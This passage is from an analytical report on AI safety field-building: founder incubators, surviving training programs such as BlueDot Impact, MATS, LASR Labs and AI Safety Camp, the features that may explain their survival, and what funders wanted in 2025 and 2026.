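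AFFINE's second seminar is due in January 2027. AFFINE said in a request for preparation funding that its core team would pay itself the minimum wage for two months. Unlike Refine's organizers, AFFINE's want to continue, but they depend on the kind of short grant that wore out Alfrink and Hepburn.

### New founder incubators

Founder incubation has recovered more fully. Catalyze Impact, Fifty Years' 5050 program and Constellation's incubator were all operating in the spring of 2026.

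Catalyze Impact most closely resembles the Longtermist Entrepreneurship (LE) Project. In *AI safety incubation program applications open*, Catalyze Impact invited people to start technical AI safety research organizations and promised them time to test how well they worked with possible co-founders. Participants could request a stipend and get advice from experienced founders. The pilot ran in London in winter 2024–25 and included 11 organizations, both companies and nonprofits.

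Catalyze also recruited funders before the founders needed them. Catalyze Impact's *AI safety seed funding network* describes a group of donors who consider three to six proposals per round and can choose for themselves or leave the decision to an expert. It suggests that $50,000 to $300,000 is enough to launch a nonprofit. EA Ventures had lacked this kind of funding, and Rethink Priorities could guarantee its founders only a few months of it.

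By March 2026 Catalyze had incubated about 15 organizations, most of which had raised at least $100,000, according to a copy of its own program page in Longterm Wiki's *The Program*. The LE Project and the Existential Security Team had each started one project. This comparison somewhat overstates Catalyze's success, because it worked when the field had more money, and some of its founders might have started their organizations anyway. But the organizations that raised $100,000 or more had at least persuaded someone outside the incubator to support them.

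About 11 of the 15 were in the pilot, so Catalyze has added only a few in the year or so since. It now mainly helps founders individually with choosing a problem, finding a co-founder and raising money, and gives them a stipend. This suits people who are ready at different times of the year, but they have less contact with other founders than they would in a cohort.

5050, a program of the investment firm Fifty Years, looks for scientists and engineers who might start companies. In February 2026, the advising blog of the University of Washington's electrical and computer engineering department shared an invitation to the program for master's students, doctoral students and postdocs (UW ECE, 2026). Recruiting through universities reaches technically skilled people who have never read an effective altruism forum. The program is free, but its announcements don't mention a stipend, so participants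 presumably live on a salary or a scholarship.

The AI version lasts about three months. According to Fifty Years, participants take weekly workshops, get individual advice from the firm's partners, visit successful startups and attend a three-day camp. They are supposed to find out whether they want to be founders and how to build something that customers will pay for and that makes AI safer.

Fifty Years' *Build an Aligned AI Future* says that 5050 has helped launch 78 companies, a count that covers every field. The most detailed results come from Britain, where the government research agency ARIA pays for the program. ARIA's *Backing great scientists to build world-changing companies with Fifty Years* reports that 86 people in two cohorts founded 26 companies, which raised more than £7.75 million, or about £300,000 per company. They worked on subjects such as robotics and immunology, so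 the figures show that 5050 can turn scientists into founders, but not that it can do so in AI safety.

A program for companies also leaves out much of what the earlier incubators tried to do. Ben Snodin found that few of the Existential Security Team's AI ideas involved a product that a founder could test with customers. 5050 can help with the ones that do, such as software for monitoring AI systems, but it would not help someone who wanted to prepare students for careers in US policy.

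Constellation, a center for AI safety researchers, runs an incubator and fellowships and hosts outside teams. Founders in the incubator can work near the people whose opinions they need, an advantage Snodin's team of generalists lacked. Constellation does not seem to have published how it pays these founders or what they have started.

People who are only considering founding something have fewer places to get advice. Two of the three inactive services in *Advisors*, from Nonlinear and Charity Entrepreneurship, advised potential founders for free.

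### Contacts, experience and distance

An organization that offers the same service as one that closed still has to build its own relationships. A professor whom Arkose might have introduced to an expert can still find experts' names online, but no longer has someone who knows them both and can explain why a conversation would be worth the expert's time. A new adviser at AI Safety Quest doesn't know what AISS told a caller in 2022 or whether the advice worked, because AISS left no public record of it.

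Most of the founders' experience has stayed in the field, but much of it is now used for purposes other than helping newcomers. Hepburn's knowledge of administration is probably more useful at Ashgro than it was at AISS, but few beginners there benefit from his experience of advising them. Gates spent years learning how to talk to skeptical researchers and then moved to a voter campaign. Shimi co-wrote *The Compendium*, which explains the risk of extinction from AI to general readers. Linsefors is an exception, since she still maintains a page for newcomers and mentored at AFFINE.

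People far from Berkeley, London and Oxford can now book a call with AI Safety Quest, and newer groups in places such as Singapore and the Philippines can offer company in person, which AISS could provide only online. But nothing has fully replaced AISS's online discussion days. AI Safety Quest's office hours come closest, but they depend on volunteers being available at the right time of day.

The need to travel remains a harder problem. Catalyze held its pilot in London, and AFFINE's online participants missed out on the unplanned whiteboard conversations that the organizers considered the most valuable part of the month. *Volunteer projects* includes a proposal for an international network of people and organizations working on AI safety, which could help isolated people find others nearby, but no one was in charge of the proposal in March 2026.

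## Similar programs that survived

Four programs with much the same aims as the closed ones are still running. BlueDot Impact teaches beginners, as RAISE did. MATS and LASR Labs train new researchers, as Refine did. AI Safety Camp takes in people whom selective programs would turn away, somewhat as AI Safety Support (AISS) did.

The surviving programs are only a rough comparison group. Nobody matched them with the closed programs by starting date, budget or type of participant, and a course differs from an incubator. They also aren't independent of each other. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, sits on the board of the London center where LASR Labs works, according to Kidd's page *About*. A program can also survive without doing much good, as long as somebody pays for it or runs it for free.

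| Program | Began | Money | Recent size | Outcomes it reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact | 2021 | $71 million raised in total | 20 staff, more than 10,000 people trained | "Hundreds" now working on making AI go well |
| MATS | Late 2021 | $20.9 million in donations in 2025 | About 120 fellows per cohort | 80% of pre-2025 alumni work in AI safety or security |
| LASR Labs | About 2022–23, as AI Safety Hub Labs | Open Philanthropy grants of about $47,000 and $289,000 | Teams of three or four, total unpublished | 90% of alumni went into AI safety or security |
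| AI Safety Camp | 2018 | $103,000 for its tenth edition | 27 public projects in early 2026 | 43 jobs and 10 new organizations by early 2025 |

### A course made from other people's readings

BlueDot Impact grew out of AGI Safety Fundamentals, a course on the risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. According to BlueDot Impact's *About us*, it started in 2021 as reading groups at the University of Cambridge. Its first course as an organization, in 2022, had 400 participants. It trained 900 people in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024. The courses are free, and according to *Technical AI Safety*, staff assign participants to live online discussion groups based on their availability.

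In a note he added to his *RAISE post-mortem* in November 2021, Toon Alfrink attributed the course's early success mainly to its use of existing materials, and much less to money, time or senior staff. He thought reusing texts made a course orders of magnitude easier to produce, and was "honestly perplexed" that nobody at RAISE had thought of it.

Alfrink was writing about a course that was only beginning to look successful. He explains well how a few people could start one with little money, but growth on BlueDot's scale cost a great deal. Open Philanthropy's *BlueDot Impact general support* (2024) announced about $5 million over two years, and in 2025 a grant listed by Good Ventures added $25.6 million over three years.

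The discussion groups may also have mattered as much as the readings. Adam Kaufman, who now works at Redwood Research, joined an AI Safety Fundamentals reading group at Harvard and made most of his close friends there. He told Coefficient Giving that being around people who planned careers in AI safety was probably necessary for him to consider one seriously. RAISE, by contrast, spent most of its effort on writing lessons.

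If "hundreds" means 500, about 5 percent of BlueDot's participants now work in the field. That is far below the rates the fellowships report, but a free course attracts many people who only want to understand the subject. The figure also doesn't show how many of the 500 would have entered the field by reading the same material on their own.

### Borrowed research problems

Stanford students started MATS while studying full-time. Fellows now spend 12 weeks in Berkeley or London working with an established mentor. MATS's *Launch your career in AI alignment & security* lists a stipend of $1,250 a week, housing, meals and $2,000 a week for computing. Fellows can apply to continue for another 6 to 12 months, and MATS says it admits over 80 percent of them.

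Refine asked its participants to find their own research agendas, whereas a MATS fellow usually starts on a problem that an expert already considers worth solving, and the expert can judge whether the work is good. Within a few months, the fellow may have a paper to show funders or employers. MATS participants have co-written more than 200 papers. The program's website highlights a 2023 paper on finding interpretable features inside language models. Its first author, Hoagy Cunningham, had written exercises for RAISE in Blackpool.

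Some MATS fellows have developed directions of their own, although Adam Shimi worried that mentors would make newcomers think alike. During the program, Marius Hobbhahn came to believe that deceptive AI was the biggest problem and that nobody was building tests for it. He developed an agenda and found colleagues there, then founded Apollo Research, which he says would not exist without MATS. MATS says in its announcement of the autumn 2026 program that 10 percent of alumni who finished before 2025 have co-founded AI safety startups that are still active. It is harder to say how many of these startups pursue ideas that the founders' mentors would have found strange.

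MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists about $20.9 million in cash donations for 2025. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures supplied $20 million of this, or 96 percent. In an appeal for 2026 funding, Kidd described MATS as well funded by Coefficient Giving. At the time, MATS was taking 100 fellows twice a year, so the 2025 donations come to roughly $100,000 per fellow, though some of the money was probably for expansion. If Coefficient Giving withdrew, no other current donor could come close to replacing it.

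The figure of 80 percent of alumni working in the field has some outside support. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers more than 600 profiles of people from nine fellowships, including MATS, and also finds about 80 percent still working in AI safety. More than 10 percent had gone on to another fellowship, so two programs can count the same person as a success. The study does not yet measure counterfactual impact. These fellowships choose from many applicants, and some of the people they choose would have found a job in the field anyway.

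LASR Labs (London AI Safety Research Labs) puts even more emphasis on papers. It began as a program of AI Safety Hub that matched students with mentors. Open Philanthropy gave that version £37,359 (about $47,000) and later gave LASR Labs £230,010 (about $289,000). At the current stipend of £15,000 per person, the larger grant would pay 15 participants and leave almost nothing for staff, so LASR presumably has other funding now.

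The next round of LASR Labs runs for 13 weeks from January 2027. Participants spend the first week comparing a handful of proposed projects, and LASR then assigns participants to teams based on their preferences. Each team has 12 weeks to write and submit a paper under a supervisor. Supervisors in past rounds have typically come from Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research or a university. LASR Labs reports that it had three papers at the main NeurIPS conference in 2025, one as an oral presentation.

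That is strong evidence that the teams can do research. Although 90 percent of alumni went into AI safety or security, this is weaker evidence that LASR changed their careers, because the program selects applicants with a skills test and an interview and looks for people who want such a job within a year. The 12-week format also rules out questions that take longer to answer, including most of those Refine hoped its participants would ask.

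### How AI Safety Camp stayed open

AI Safety Camp has survived on much less money. It first ran in 2018, and Linda Linsefors was one of its founders. Participants work part time in online teams for three months, on projects proposed by "research leads" who don't have to be well known. By the end of 2023 the camp had run eight editions with 251 participants.

FTX's collapse nearly closed AI Safety Camp. Some of its grants had come from FTX money, and the organizers froze $255,000 in case they had to give it back. In June 2023 they also froze a year's salary for three staff. The operations coordinator had to leave, and Linsefors and Remmelt Ellen decided to run the ninth edition as volunteers. The camp still had $99,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), but it was earmarked for participants' stipends.

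The ninth edition still drew 130 people, about four times the average of the first eight. Research leads had begun to choose their own teammates, which had been the organizers' most time-consuming task. In January 2024, during the edition, the organizers wrote in *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* that they had no savings left to run another and would take other jobs if they couldn't get funding for a tenth.

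Five donors had offered AI Safety Camp $7,000 on Manifund, but they would get it back unless the total reached $28,000. Manifund's staff extended the deadline by two weeks at the organizers' request, and the appeal raised $65,500. The camp also got $7,500 from other private donors and $30,000 in SFF's "speculation grants", smaller awards made outside its main recommendations. This was enough for a low-budget tenth edition in early 2025, for which 405 people applied.

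By January 2025, AI Safety Camp's organizers were asking for money again, and Remmelt Ellen (2025) linked to their appeal in *We don't want to post again*. It set targets of $15,000 to support ten projects without running a full program, $40,000 to run a small edition, and $300,000 to run the full version. Linsefors calculated that 76 percent of the $300,000 would go to stipends. She was leaving, but said this was because she gets tired of running the same event, not because anything was wrong with the camp. Ellen and Robert Kralisch stayed on, and the camp's *11th edition* offered 27 public projects.

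AI Safety Camp's funding has since improved a little. SFF offered to match up to $110,000 in donations, and by early 2026 the camp said $50,000 of the match was left. Donors had apparently given about $60,000, which comes to $120,000 with the match, slightly less than the $126,000 in basic costs for the twelfth edition.

AISS and the camp, both co-founded by Linsefors, faced the same funding shortage in 2023. The camp seems to have survived largely because of its alumni. Lucius Bushnaq, who took part in 2022 and later worked at Apollo Research, gave €5,000 when he heard that the camp had no funding, which seemed "insane" to him. He knew the program firsthand, so he had little reason to defer to a grantmaker's refusal. The private donor who hesitated over AISS had no such knowledge. Some of the camp's alumni also had salaries by then, whereas many of the people AISS advised were students.

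The camp also announced publicly that it was about to close, giving a date and the amount of money it needed. JJ Hepburn announced AISS's pause after its money and his own energy had run out. An earlier public appeal might have helped AISS, but it would have needed people willing to work unpaid in the meantime, as Linsefors and Ellen did. Not everyone can afford to do that, and other founders shouldn't have to.

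The larger funders had reasons for not funding the camp. Oliver Habryka, who evaluated it for the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), felt good about the fund's grants to earlier editions. But he was excited by only a small fraction of the new research leads, so he did not think the camp's past record was a reliable guide. Linsefors replied that the camp was deliberately open to many kinds of projects, because even MATS must reject some people worth training. She mentioned one participant who regretted joining, but said she had met many who found it valuable.

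Habryka and the alumni may both be right, since they were mostly judging different camps. Bushnaq's 2022 project had an established mentor, and he admitted he had paid little attention to the 2023 camp. The record since then is too recent to settle the question.

Arb Research, which the organizers paid to assess the camp, made a preliminary estimate that it produced one new AI safety researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000. The estimate is not fully independent, because the camp lists Arb among the organizations that grew out of conversations there. The programs' lists of successes also overlap. Apollo Research appears on both the camp's list and MATS's, and the AI Standards Lab, which Refine's Chin Ze Shen helped found, began as a camp project.

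### Which features separate the two groups

Five features could plausibly explain why these four lasted.

| Program | Used existing material | Visible output | Senior mentors | More than one leader | Large, repeated grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact | Yes | Enrollment | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| MATS | Mentors' agendas | Papers, organizations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LASR Labs | Proposed projects | Papers | Yes | Unclear | Moderate |
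| AI Safety Camp | Leads' proposals | Papers, organizations | Few | Yes | No |
| *Closed:* RAISE | Partly | Lessons | No | No | No |
| AISS | Mostly | Little | Partly | Until 2021 | No |
| Refine | No | Forum posts | One | No | No |
| Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project | Partly | One funded project | Advisers | Yes | Yes |
| Existential Security Team | Partly | One launch | No | One leader, team of four | Through its institute |
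| Arkose | Yes | Survey answers | By introduction | One after another | One |

None of the five factors cleanly separates the programs that survived from those that closed. Reusing material made BlueDot much cheaper to start than RAISE, but Arkose, which also sent people to existing papers, closed. Senior mentors are central to MATS and LASR Labs, but AI Safety Camp now runs largely without them.

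Visible output comes closer to explaining why these programs survived. Three of the four have produced research, and all four have large numbers of participants or alumni with jobs. RAISE's lessons and Refine's forum posts were less convincing. Output also takes time to accumulate. Refine's participants did some of their best work after Shimi had closed the program, while MATS was still running when its early fellows founded organizations, and it received some of the credit.

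Linsefors's two departures are the best evidence that a program should have several leaders. When she left AISS, Hepburn had to apply for all its funding, whereas the camp still had two experienced organizers when she left it in 2025. At MATS, Kidd took part in the pilot, sent an organizer a document on how to improve the program, and then joined the team, which he has co-led with Christian Smith since late 2022. However, the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project began with three founders and still closed for lack of staff. Arkose replaced its director without trouble but ran out of money a year later.

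A large, steady funder seems to have been the biggest advantage, because it gave MATS and BlueDot time to improve and spared their leaders the constant funding applications that wore Hepburn out. But the camp survived without such a funder, and the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project closed with more than half of its main grant unspent. Money can also follow success, as it did for BlueDot, which had already taught more than a thousand people when its grants grew to millions. MATS, by contrast, received its first $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy about a year after it began.

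Ten programs are too few to choose between these explanations. Suppose five of the ten had some feature that made no difference to survival. There would still be about a 26 percent chance that at least three of the four survivors had it. Someone who checked five such features, each unrelated to the others, would have a 78 percent chance of finding at least one shared by at least three survivors.

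### What funders wanted in 2025 and 2026

Coefficient Giving's team for what it calls capacity building, which is mostly field-building, had 11 staff and gave away more than $150 million in 2025. In March 2026 one of its members, Asya Bergal, published *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* because she thought the field undervalued such work. She believed that many people about to join large safety organizations could instead found or help lead capacity-building organizations, and would do more good that way.

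Bergal's basic argument is that someone who spends a little time persuading an equally able friend to work on AI safety for life nearly doubles their own contribution. This works only if such friends are not too hard to persuade, so she relied on surveys from 2020 and 2023 to show that programs do change careers. In the 2023 survey, 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, named the most important influences on their careers. Without prompting, 60 percent put a program that her team funded among their top four. University groups were named most often, at 25 percent, followed by 80,000 Hours at 20 percent and effective altruism conferences at 12 percent.

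Bergal warned that the funder ran the survey, which may have made respondents think of its grantees, and that it found some respondents through those grantees. Only six people named MATS and five named the online AGI Safety Fundamentals course. The answers mostly reflect 2020 to 2022, when both programs were new, so these low counts aren't evidence against either. But they also offer little support for the very large grants both have received since.

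Shimi gave up Refine on the grounds that training researchers takes too long. A commenter on the post made a newer version of this argument, guessing that half of the people who started in the next year would never catch up with AI systems at research. Bergal answered that many people she had seen enter the field were doing useful work within a year. The commenter agreed that the argument applied much less to policy and communication.

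Bergal's team wanted, among other things, more writing and videos for new audiences, retreats where students meet professionals, large events for newcomers, and San Francisco area programs for mid-career people. It preferred to leave small grants to others. Open Philanthropy had already handed its funding of most university AI safety groups to Kairos, a field-building organization that it expected to support the organizers more actively.

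BlueDot now also makes small grants, and has awarded $12.6 million to people changing careers or starting projects. BlueDot Impact's *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants* says that its rapid grants, originally meant mainly for computing costs, can now pay for events and for work that brings people into the field. A team like the one behind AISS would have more places to apply today. But over 40 percent of the money BlueDot has raised came from Open Philanthropy, so the benefit to a new applicant is mainly that another organization reviews the application.

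In 2025, 86 percent of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) money went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. SFF wants other donors to share the cost of the programs it funds. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* introduced pledges to match outside donations, like the one AI Safety Camp received. These pledges favor programs whose alumni or admirers can donate, and are of little use to programs for students without connections.

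Training programs are also looking for new founders. MATS now has a track for people who want to start AI safety organizations or field-building programs, with founders and directors as mentors. BlueDot Impact's *Startup studio* announced a trial in which BlueDot would define a problem, recruit someone to lead the work and help find funding. BlueDot estimated that about 2,000 people worked full time on AI safety, and it wanted that number to reach 100,000 by 2030.

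Arkose failed to raise $200,000 only months before Bergal asked for more organizations. Funders who want many more founders may still reject a particular team, and Bergal's appeal was aimed at people who could get jobs at the best-known safety organizations. Coefficient Giving seems to want to reach Arkose's audience, since Bergal's list includes introductory workshops for academics, but it may prefer to do so in person. Bergal suspected that people take a career change more seriously when they meet others at a similar stage, and her team funds FAR AI's events for researchers.

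Calls can work too, by Bergal's own evidence. Neel Nanda, a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, told her that a call with 80,000 Hours had persuaded him to stop waiting for certainty and had put him in touch with people in the field. So the use of calls probably doesn't by itself explain why Arkose got no grant. Bergal also listed ways capacity building can do harm, including alienating people who might otherwise have been sympathetic. Arkose had guessed that its funders were afraid of this.
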